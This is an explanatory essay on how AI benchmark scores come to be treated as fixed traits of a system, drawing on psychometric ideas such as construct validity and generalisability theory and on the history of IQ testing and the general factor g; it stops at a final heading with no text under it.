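# How a single evaluation score comes to be treated as a fixed property of an AI system

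## From a test result to a claim about the system

AI developers and researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They run a system on the tasks, grade its answers and compute a score, usually the percentage it got right. The score describes how one system did on those tasks, run in a certain way on a certain date. Most people who read it want to know something more lasting, such as how good the system is at mathematics or whether it is safe to use.

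Reification means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. People reify an AI evaluation score when they move from "this system scored 80% on this test, run this way" to "this system has an 80% level of that ability". This step is sometimes justified. Physicists took it with temperature and eventually had good reasons to, while psychologists have argued for over a century about whether it is justified for intelligence scores. Anyone who objects that a score has been reified therefore has to specify which evidence is missing, and most of the tools for doing so come from the theory of psychological testing.

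### How a score turns into a trait

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a framework for judging claims about AI systems, gives the example of a system that answers 15 of 20 problems, or 75%, from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. An evaluator concludes that the system is proficient in competition-level algebra, and somebody else concludes that it has human-level skill in mathematical reasoning. Each conclusion adds something that the 20 answers do not contain, even though it reads like a paraphrase of the statement before it.

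A claim about a system rests on assumptions that begin with the choice of tasks. Twenty problems may stand in for a much larger set that nobody has written down, and how they were chosen affects the result. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, gives the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result does not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers.

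Most of the 445 benchmarks (81.3%) grade runs at least partly by exact matching, which gives credit only when the answer is identical to a stored one. Such grading rules can themselves cause changes in scores. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) cites a case in which the language model GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates. The updated model formatted its code differently, and the grading rule did not accept the new format.

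The results are then averaged. A system that misses five problems scattered across the test and one that misses every geometry problem could both score 75%. The benchmark's designers also choose a name for the ability the average is meant to measure, and that name doesn't come from the data. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school word problems with short answers, graded by exact match, and it is supposed to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

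When a test result becomes a claim about the system, the measurement conditions tend to drop out of the report. These are everything besides the model that affects a score: the test items, the prompt, the computing budget, the grader, the date and the harness, which is the software around a model during a test (prompts, tools, memory handling and control loop). A paper's methods section may list many of them, but the table that other people copy has columns only for the model and its score. With commercial systems, even a careful evaluator may not know the conditions. Harding and Sharadin point out that the developer may add content filters, hidden instructions or calls to outside tools that the user never sees.

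Last, people use the name to explain and predict. They say the system solved the problem because it reasons well, or that it will manage contract law because it reasons well. The explanation is circular if the test was the only evidence of good reasoning. The prediction may be true, but nobody has tested it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the end state, in which a limited technical performance has become public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety". This can happen without anyone saying anything false about the test. The consequences can also be legal. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for sorting AI models by systemic risk.

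### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists distinguish between a score's reliability, which is how closely it repeats when the measurement is repeated, and its validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement between graders is part of reliability, and it matters more now that evaluators often use another language model to do the grading. In *Measurement Without Validity*, a preprint about tests of AI agents, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers and found that 26 report no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban selected the papers by hand to cover known kinds of failure, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field. The preprint's more useful point is that graders can agree perfectly on a score that tells us little. If a simulated customer behaves unlike real customers, agreement on every conversation doesn't show how the system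 would handle real ones.

That failure is one of construct validity, which is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. That thing, such as anxiety, reasoning or honesty, is called the construct, and it is an ability or disposition that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of the idea. In its hypothetical example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed an exam. A psychologist can use X to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures. But if the psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could reply that it measures academic ambition instead. The psychologist then needs other evidence. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness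 and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. They held that this network gives the construct its meaning, so a construct with few such laws is vague. They also thought validators should estimate how much of the variation in scores the construct accounts for, rather than conclude that a test simply "is valid".

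Their account of when a score should not be read as a trait applies to AI with little change. They wrote that if a passing influence changes scores widely, this limits how far any one result can be read as the person's typical behaviour. Their examples include a change of examiner, a change of instructions from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer", and coaching. For coaching, they borrowed a distinction from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test result, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the test result, the test has poor validity. Training a model on questions that resemble the benchmark can be treated as a form of coaching.

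The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures capture the same construct because they share a name. For example, two questionnaires on motivation in sport each had a scale called "competition", but a statistical comparison linked one scale to the wish to perform well against others and the other to the wish to master the task. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem with "aggressiveness". If one psychologist means open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. The same problem can arise in AI evaluation. About 82 of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed (18.5%) are for "reasoning", and a system's rank on one doesn't guarantee the same rank on another.

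Two recent frameworks apply the older theory to benchmarks, and both ask evaluators to start from the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues separate claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct. From the system's 15 correct Olympiad answers, one might conclude that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The answers support this claim fairly well because the problems draw on similar techniques, and anyone can check it by giving the system the textbook questions. They hardly support a claim about a construct such as expert human reasoning, which includes common sense and adaptability, because Olympiad problems test very little of either. A benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning may still be good evidence for a narrower claim.

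Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the same thought as a piece of logic:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A is the set of assumptions that must also hold for the conclusion to follow. The procedure is to state I exactly, identify the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow I to what the evidence supports. In these terms, reification means drawing I from M(F) without specifying A. This approach follows the tradition that locates validity in the interpretation of a score, while a rival tradition locates it in the test itself and makes it depend on whether the attribute causes the scores.

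### Sampling error, and what more questions cannot fix

The conclusion that needs the fewest assumptions is that the system would do about as well on more questions of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three assumptions it requires. The test items must be independent of the model (for example, the developer has not trained on them); they must be drawn independently from one fixed population; and there must be enough of them. When these assumptions hold, the observed error rate estimates the model's error rate over the whole population.

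How good an estimate it is depends on a short formula. If a system gets a proportion p of n items right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a score of 80% on 500 items the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 0.018, which gives a range of about ±3.5 percentage points. For the 15 Olympiad problems out of 20 the same arithmetic gives roughly ±19 points, before anyone has asked what the problems measure. Four times as many items halve the range.

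This range covers only part of the score's uncertainty. It describes how much the score would vary if the same people drew another 500 items from the same source and ran them with the same prompt, harness and grader. Suppose the harness lowers one model's score by four points and doesn't affect another's. Every answer is produced in that harness, so going from 500 items to 5,000 would give a more exact estimate of how each model does in it, but would not remove the four-point loss.

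Test theorists have a figure for this problem, the generalisability coefficient. To compute it, researchers need results from many models under varied conditions, from which they estimate several variances. Model variance is how much models differ once one averages over items and harnesses. The model-by-item interaction is the extent to which particular models do unexpectedly well or badly on particular items, and the model-by-harness interaction is the same for harnesses. Each interaction variance shrinks in proportion to the number of conditions sampled:

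G = model variance / (model variance + model-by-item variance / number of items + model-by-harness variance / number of harnesses)

A value near 1 means that the ranking of the models would come out much the same with fresh items and fresh harnesses.

In this invented example, the model variance is 25 (models typically differ from the average by five points), the model-by-item variance is 500 and the model-by-harness variance is 16.

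| Design (invented numbers) | Calculation | G |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one harness | 25 / (25 + 1 + 16) | 0.60 |
| 5,000 items, one harness | 25 / (25 + 0.1 + 16) | 0.61 |
| 500 items, four harnesses | 25 / (25 + 1 + 4) | 0.83 |

Using ten times as many questions reduces the uncertainty by one hundredth of the scale, while adding three harnesses reduces it by almost a quarter of the scale, provided they are a fair sample of the harnesses the claim is meant to cover.

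Effects that all models share, such as a harness that adds five points to every score, do not enter this coefficient because they do not change the ranking. They do matter to anyone who wants to know whether a model scores 80% or 75%, and for that purpose G overstates the reliability of the score. The coefficient also depends on the scope of the claim. If a company wants to know only which model does best in the one harness it will use, that harness is no longer a sample from a larger set. The interaction between model and harness then counts as part of the differences the company cares about, and the first design in the table gives 41/42, or 0.98. The same data can therefore be excellent evidence about models in one harness but only mediocre evidence about models in general.

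The harness is one of several test conditions that can affect a score. In τ-Bench, a benchmark where an AI agent serves simulated shop customers, another condition is the language model that plays the customer. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on that model. An evaluator who uses only one model as the customer has sampled that condition once, no matter how many conversations they run.

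### What a capability score refers to

Whether a 9-point shift is an error or a new fact depends on what one thinks the score measures. Philosophers and test theorists have defended three views on what that is.

Realists say that a good score tracks a real trait that causes the answers. Many statistical models of tests posit a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains the pattern of observed scores. In 2003 Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that such models make consistent sense only if the latent variable is real. They added a restriction that people often forget, which is that the causal claim in the standard models is about how differences in the trait between people produce differences in their scores. To draw conclusions about what happens inside one person, researchers must also model the processes within that person.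 By the same reasoning, a latent variable that separates forty AI models does not necessarily describe a mechanism at work in any one of them.

For a realist, the error is treating a sum of scores as their cause. Borsboom (2006) makes this point about principal components, which are weighted sums that summarise many correlated tests. The test scores determine the component, just as item scores determine a total, so the component cannot have produced them. The same is true of a benchmark average. A realist needs separate evidence of a common cause to claim that an ability lies behind the average.

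Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within the individual subject. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credited him with spelling out the strong assumptions that latent-variable models need. Hood raised a different objection in 2013, which Peterson describes in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*. He argued that a researcher can choose a latent-variable model without committing to the existence of the construct.

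Operationalists, by contrast, hold that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. For them, "mathematical ability" is shorthand for what this test, run this way, yields, and it is a mistake to refer to any ability beyond the test. Cronbach and Meehl were arguing against colleagues who leaned this way. Spiker and McCandless wanted to replace validation with a list of how strongly each test predicts other observed variables, and Anastasi had called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything more than its criterion. This position avoids reification, but it has serious drawbacks. Cronbach and Meehl replied that a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has ever computed a correlation with the test, and needs some general construct to do it. A firm that wants to use an AI system on its own documents has the same problem. A strict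 operationalist would also have to say that changing the harness changes the quantity being measured, so two laboratories with different harnesses could not be said to disagree.

Harding and Sharadin defend a third answer, that a capability is a disposition, something a system would do if certain conditions held. They identify the model with its trained parameters and architecture, and count nearly everything else, from the prompt to the rule for sampling words, as background conditions. They propose that a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". In their sense, a model "tries" to add two numbers when adding is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply an inner will. Their behavioural check is that the output should change when someone changes the numbers and stay the same when someone only rewords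 the question. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 because the user told it to print 57 whatever the question, it fails this check even though the answer is correct.

On this account, there are two mistakes to avoid when interpreting a score. The first is to infer inability from a low score when a different prompt might have brought the ability out. Harding and Sharadin compare this to an expert in forged vases who fails in a badly lit room but still has the expertise. The second is to infer ability from a high score that the model reached in some other way. They cite work on BERT, an earlier language model, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as looking for shared words. Its performance fell on examples designed to defeat those shortcuts. According to another study they cite, GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions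 about cause and effect.

Not every capability is tied to one set of conditions. A model has a generic ability, as Harding and Sharadin define it, if there are some conditions in which it succeeds, and that ability stays the same however one elicits it. A deployment-specific ability, in their terms, is tied to the conditions of a particular use. A model behind a perfect content filter would keep the generic ability to write hate speech but lack the deployment-specific one. They also distinguish a model's ability to do a task from how often it attempts it. Training on human ratings makes a model attempt harmful tasks much less often but, they argue, leaves its ability to do them mostly intact. How often a model attempts a task is a matter of propensity, which is what a system tends to do under stated conditions whether or not it can do otherwise, and must be measured separately.

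If a score drops from 80% to 62% when an evaluator swaps the harness (an invented case), a realist will suspect interference with the measurement or begin to doubt that the test measures a single trait. An operationalist will see two different quantities that don't conflict. Harding and Sharadin would treat the 80% as the better guide to what the model can do, provided it reached that score by doing the task, and the 62% as the better guide to what a user of the second harness will get. Their dispositional account seems the most useful of the three for claims about AI systems, because under it speakers must specify which claim they are making. But the claim that a model can succeed under some set of conditions is very hard to refute, since nobody can try them all, and a string of poor results shows only that the evaluators have not yet found the right prompt. Harding and Sharadin also concede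 that behaviour alone will never fully settle what best explains an output.

### How often the support is missing

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made an influential complaint about unsupported benchmark names in 2021. Their definition of a benchmark, which Branford and Kraft quote, is a dataset and a metric "conceptualized as representing one or more specific tasks or sets of abilities". The weakness is already in this definition, because someone has to decide what the dataset and metric represent. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's summary, Raji and colleagues argued that a benchmark can faithfully represent a task only when the task is well specified. They argued that many general-purpose language benchmarks fail this condition, including SuperGLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests.

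Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for some conferences and 2020 to 2024 for others. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each of these, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what claims the paper made.

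Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a definition that people broadly agree on. Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare results, so in most of them a reader cannot tell whether a gap of two points exceeds the sampling error. Just over half (53.4%) offer evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers were generous, and an author's suggestion that the design better captures what users want could count. Fewer than a third (31.2%) compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

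Benchmarks often reuse old material, but the review gives inconsistent figures for how often. Its results section reports that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from existing benchmarks and 38.2% draw on human exams and other existing sources. Its recommendations give 38.2% for earlier benchmarks and human exams combined, which cannot be right if 42.6% reuse data from existing benchmarks alone. Either way, reuse weakens the link between a benchmark's score and its name. Somebody else chose the reused items for another purpose, and older items are more likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

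The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. When second reviewers went over 46 of the papers, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Caban, using a related statistic, would ask for at least 0.67 even in exploratory work. The sample also consists of conference papers, whereas many of the scores that reach the public come from developers' own announcements. The reviewers coded what authors wrote, not what readers concluded, and a carefully written paper can still be misreported in headlines. A benchmark with a contested definition may also still rank systems in a useful order. The review does establish that, for a large share of published benchmarks, the paper doesn't contain what a reader would need to check whether the score supports a claim about ability.

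## Intelligence quotients and the general factor g

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, compares a person's results on a set of mental tasks with other people's. Psychologists compute the general factor, written g, from the correlations among scores on many such tasks. They still disagree about whether g is something people have or a summary of those correlations.

### Binet's scale

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built their scale to identify children who needed special classes. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) describes a series of short tests in order of difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In another, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a cube of wood by sight. The examination took at most twenty minutes, and the examiner reported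 how many years the child was ahead of or behind normal children.

Binet took the result to describe only the child's present state, and he declined to predict whether a backward child would remain so. He also wrote that the scale did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid on top of one another as lengths can. The scale ranked children, though he added that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure".

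He was less careful elsewhere in the article. He believed that his tests isolated "natural intelligence" from schooling because they avoided reading, writing and rote learning. That is a claim about a trait, and leaving out school exercises isn't enough to establish it.

In 1909 Binet protested against treating such results as permanent. In a passage from *Les idées modernes sur les enfants* that Today in Science History reprints, he attacked the idea that a person's intelligence is "a fixed quantity" as "brutal pessimism". One practical reason he gave, quoted in The Hechinger Report's *Even the father of IQ tests*, was that teachers who believed it lost interest in their weaker pupils.

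In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and the American psychologist Lewis Terman multiplied this quotient by 100 in his 1916 revision of Binet's scale. A ten-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old gets 120. Saying that the child has "an IQ of 120" instead of "is two years ahead at ten" leaves out the age, so the same description could apply to that person at forty.

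### Spearman's common function

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, had meanwhile come to general intelligence from another direction. In 1904, in an article called *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, he compared boys' examination ranks at an English preparatory school with their musical talent and their ability to tell which of two notes was higher. These are the correlations he observed:

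| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists now call the positive manifold. Later studies have repeatedly found it with other tests and other people. Spearman was also struck that the correlations almost always fall as one reads to the right or downwards (mathematics and music are an exception), and he called this order a hierarchy.

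Spearman then tried to remove the effect of measurement error. Among 24 children at a village school, rankings of intelligence had an average correlation of 0.38 with tests of hearing, sight and touch. The intelligence rankings correlated 0.55 with one another and the sensory tests only 0.25, so neither set was very reliable. Spearman divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives approximately 1, and concluded that the intelligence rankings had the same thing in common as the sensory tests did. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from 24 children and a correction that more than doubles the observed correlation.

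Spearman attributed the correlations among dissimilar abilities to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which leaves room for more than one cause, and said that its nature lay outside the scope of his article. But he thought his result didn't depend on how intelligence was tested or who was tested, provided that the methods were adequate. His own article gives some reason to doubt this, because the correlations were higher when pupils had practised and when nothing distracted them, and figures from Columbia University fitted the hierarchy only partly. Spearman attributed the partial fit to students choosing which subjects to work at.

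Spearman later thought that g tapped into "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), he described a common supply of energy that drives separate "engines" for particular tasks. The correlations between test scores are compatible with this account, but they contain no information about energy.

### The American tests

Terman and other American testers treated IQ as largely inherited and drew conclusions for social policy. Crump Lab's *Intelligence testing* quotes Terman as expecting testing to result in "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness". During the First World War the US Army tested about 1.7 million men. According to History Matters, the army's use of the tests gave psychology new credibility and provoked a public argument about whether experts could assign people their place in life.

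The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the testers in a series of articles for the *New Republic*. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) argued that people mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. He pointed out that people have learned to isolate length and weight in any object, whether a soldier or a brick. In *The Future For The Tests*, he asked how Terman could claim to measure hereditary endowment when his observations began at the age of four.

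Carl Brigham, one of the testers, eventually reached a similar view. In 1923 he had used the army results to rank immigrant groups by intelligence, but in 1930 he withdrew his conclusions. He wrote that most psychologists in the field had committed a "naming fallacy" by treating a test score as a measure of the faculty that the test's name suggested.

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring offered what looked like a way to avoid this fallacy. He proposed to define measurable intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test, writing that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant this as a narrow starting definition, to be used until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often quote it as pure operationalism.

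Within a few pages, Boring went further. He wrote that intelligence is something like power in physics, and that special abilities are the machines that use it. He also claimed that it develops little in adult life and is largely predetermined by the age of five. He based this last claim on the observation that children keep roughly the same rank as they grow up, but one would also expect stable ranks if their circumstances stayed the same. Boring acknowledged that heredity was an open question. He also warned readers that a low score did not characterise a whole mind, and mentioned army surgeons who did poorly on the tests but were good at their work.

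### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis is a family of methods for describing many correlated measurements with a few numbers. Principal component analysis, its simplest relative, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. The first step is to rescale each test's scores to a variance of 1, so the total variance of K tests is K.

Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at r. The best weights are then equal, and the variance of the simple sum is K + K(K − 1)r, which is K variances plus one term for each ordered pair of tests. Dividing by K, so that the squared weights add up to 1, gives 1 + (K − 1)r. As a share of the total variance, the first component therefore takes

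(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

For ten tests at r = 0.5, the first component's share of the variance is 5.5/10, or 55%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 10%. Spearman's six measures have an average correlation of 0.61, and their first component accounts for about 68%. The formula depends only on the number of tests and their correlation, so any process that makes ten tests correlate at 0.5 will produce a first component of 55%. The same applies when the data come from language models, whose benchmark scores also tend to correlate positively.

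Factor analysis proper goes further, because it starts from a model of where the scores come from. In the one-factor model, a person's score on test i is

score = λᵢ × g + a part specific to that test

where λᵢ, the loading, is the strength of the test's connection to the common factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two tests correlate only through g, and their correlation equals λᵢ × λⱼ. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 each have a loading of √0.5, or 0.71, and g accounts for half the variance in each.

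Unlike a principal component, which one can compute from any data, this model can fail. If correlations are products of loadings, then for any four tests

r₁₃ × r₂₄ − r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0

Spearman called this expression a tetrad difference and used it to look for a general factor. The one-factor model also explains his hierarchy, since it implies that each column of the table should be a fixed multiple of any other. In his data, the correlations for classics are between 1.02 and 1.16 times those for French, which is fairly close to a fixed multiple, so the model described his schoolboys quite well. Whether the factor corresponded to a single cause in the boys was a separate question.

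### Thomson's dice

To answer it, Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice, because everybody could see what caused the scores. A boy's score on one test is the total of a set of dice. For the next test, some of the dice stay on the table and count again, and the experimenter throws fresh ones to complete the set. The correlation between the two tests is then

r = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

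If the same 19 dice count in all ten tests, they act as a general factor and the correlations form a perfect hierarchy. Thomson then designed a second set of ten tests with no general factor. It used 145 dice, of which 109 counted in only one test each and the other 36 counted in two to five. Tests d and e, for instance, used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, so their correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24.

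The correlations in the two tables differed by only 0.016 on average. Thomson calculated that a psychologist would have to test more than 1,000 people to have any hope of telling the tables apart. He and his students also threw the dice, 5,220 in all, to imitate a class of 36 boys. At the time, Spearman tested for a general factor by checking whether the columns of a table correlated at 1 after a correction for sampling error. Four pairs of columns met his standard for inclusion, and their corrected correlations averaged 1.04, so the dice scores passed his test for a general factor.

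Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random, but argued that Spearman's criterion couldn't distinguish such overlaps from a general factor, and so couldn't prove that there was one. He warned readers against concluding that general ability is a fiction, since the mathematics left that question open.

In later work he let chance arrange the overlaps. Suppose the mind contains N small independent elements, which Thomson called bonds and never identified with anything in the brain. One test draws on a random share p of them and another on a random share q. They will have about pqN bonds in common, so by the dice formula

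r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

With 1,000 bonds, a test that uses 640 and a test that uses 360 will share about 230, and they will correlate at √(0.64 × 0.36), or 0.48. If p and q are the proportions of bonds that two tests use, their expected correlation is √(pq), which equals √p × √q (here 0.8 × 0.6). This is the form of the one-factor model, with √p and √q as the loadings. The expected tetrad differences are therefore all zero, and a factor analyst would find a general factor among abilities that have no single common cause.

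Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a commentary hostile to Thomson, replies that Thomson's model assumes the general ability it was meant to do without. Since every bond can help with every test, he argues, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the share of bonds a test uses amounts to its loading on g. He adds that if it is wrong to reify g, it is worse to reify a thousand little gs. He also complains that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among its bonds or combine the partial answers.

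The last complaint is fair, and it would count against bonds as a theory of the brain. The first largely restates Thomson's result. The equations are the same, so we can't tell from the correlations whether people differ in one thing or in many. Thomson moved towards Spearman for a while. In 1950 he wrote that factors might be no more real than an index of the cost of living, but that g might become real in the sense of being useful and influential in people's lives. Tredoux notes that Thomson dropped this concession from the next edition of his book.

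*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports three objections to the sampling model from the psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen. First, if a high loading means that a test uses many bonds, very narrow tests should have low loadings, but some don't. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related but correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tasks correlate highly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the model predicts a general decline. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn later revived the model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009).

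### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they call mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated, but during childhood each one helps the others develop. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

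dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Cᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Cᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Cᵢ is the ceiling it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it (the sum leaves out ability i itself). Growth stops when

xᵢ = Cᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus a contribution from all the others.

In their main simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 imaginary people 16 abilities each, with uncorrelated ceilings averaging 3 and every M set to 0.05. The abilities settled at about 12 on average and correlated at about 0.5 across people. A one-factor model fit the results well. When they instead set every M to zero and made the ceilings correlate at 0.5, as a common cause might, the results were almost the same. The factor disappeared when the abilities didn't help each other and the ceilings were uncorrelated.

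In the mutualism simulation, people can have the same high g score for different reasons. One person may have an exceptionally high ceiling for memory, another may have one for language, and a third may have no low ceilings. A researcher looking for the biological basis of g would find nothing that all three shared.

The simulation shows only that such a process is possible, and its numbers are arbitrary. But because it describes development, researchers can look for evidence in how children change. The simulation fits quite well with the old observation that scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18, while scores from late childhood predict them well. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested the idea more directly by giving vocabulary and reasoning tests twice to 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those with better vocabularies at the start made larger gains in reasoning,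 and the reverse was also true. Mutualism predicts this pattern, although an unmeasured influence on both abilities could also produce it.

### Gould's charge and the replies

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981, revised in 1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence testers of reification. He argued that they had turned an abstraction into a thing located in the head, given it a single number and ranked people by it. He mainly disputed the belief that a strong first component reveals a real entity. He wrote that his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies would all rise together over ten years. These measurements would yield a strong first component, but nobody would conclude that a single entity lay behind them.

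Gould also argued that g depends on how the analyst draws the axes. In an invented example, two verbal and two mathematical tests correlate at 0.7 within each pair and 0.4 across pairs. The first component is general and explains 62.5% of the variance, while the second contrasts verbal with mathematical tests and explains 22.5%. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a mainly verbal component and a mainly mathematical one, each explaining 42.5%, and no general component. Both solutions explain the same 85% of the variance. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone had used rotation in the 1930s to replace g with several "primary mental abilities", and Gould took this to mean that g could not be a fact about the mind.

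Rotation is a weaker argument than it looks. Keeping the rotated axes independent forces the verbal component to correlate slightly with the mathematical tests. Without that restriction, the verbal and mathematical factors correlate at 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and that correlation needs explaining too. Thurstone eventually accepted correlated factors, and with them the possibility of a higher-level general factor.

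John Carroll, a psychologist who reviewed Gould's book in 1995 and thought it misrepresented factor analysis, had already published the largest survey of the evidence, *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993). He reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged abilities in three layers, with many narrow ones at the bottom, about eight broad ones in the middle and a general factor at the top. His survey makes it hard to dismiss g as an accident of a few test batteries, but it doesn't identify a cause, since Thomson's bonds and mutualism would also produce a general factor almost everywhere.

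General factors from different test batteries correlate strongly, which is evidence against the objection that each battery has its own g, depending on which tests it includes. In *Just one g*, Wendy Johnson and colleagues (2004) compared three batteries taken by the same 436 adults and found that the batteries' general factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. In a second study, with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, the correlations were at least 0.95, except for those involving one narrow test of matrix puzzles, where the lowest was 0.77. These are correlations between estimated factors, after the analysis has removed error and test-specific variance, so actual scores agree less closely.

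This is probably the best reply to the charge that g is arbitrary, because it shows that the result holds when one of the measurement conditions changes. But it doesn't settle what g is. Splitting the 16 abilities in the mutualism simulation into two batteries would also produce general factors that correlate almost perfectly, and two broad batteries that sampled the same pool of bonds would give a similar result.

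Defenders also point out that the scores predict performance at school and work. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about 0.5. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between a general factor at age 11 and a general factor of examination results at 16. Estimates for job performance have fallen from 0.51 in a widely cited 1998 review to 0.31 in Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022), who concluded that earlier researchers had overcorrected their data. Even the lower figure is useful to an employer. But a cost-of-living index can predict wage demands without being a force that acts on wages, and g could predict grades in the same way.

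Gould's reliability as a critic was itself disputed. His book opens with Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician who measured the volume of skulls in the 1830s and 1840s and ranked human races by the averages. Gould reanalysed Morton's published figures and argued that unconscious prejudice had distorted them. Morton first filled the skulls with seed, which packs unevenly, and later switched to lead shot. After the switch, the African average rose by more than five cubic inches and the others by about two. Gould suspected that Morton had packed the seed more loosely in skulls he expected to be small.

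In 2011 Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured nearly half of Morton's skulls. They found few errors, and those they found didn't favour Morton's racial views, so they concluded that Gould, not Morton, had been biased. The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied in 2014 that Gould had already accepted the measurements made with shot, and that remeasuring the skulls couldn't show what had gone wrong with those made with seed. In 2018 Paul Wolff Mitchell published Morton's lost seed measurements, which he thought undermined Gould's account of how the seed was packed. He argued that the bias lay in Morton's interpretation of the measurements, and noted that the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had used similar ones to argue for racial equality. Gould seems to have been wrong about at least part of the Morton case, but his argument about factor analysis doesn't depend on it.

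### Between people and within one person

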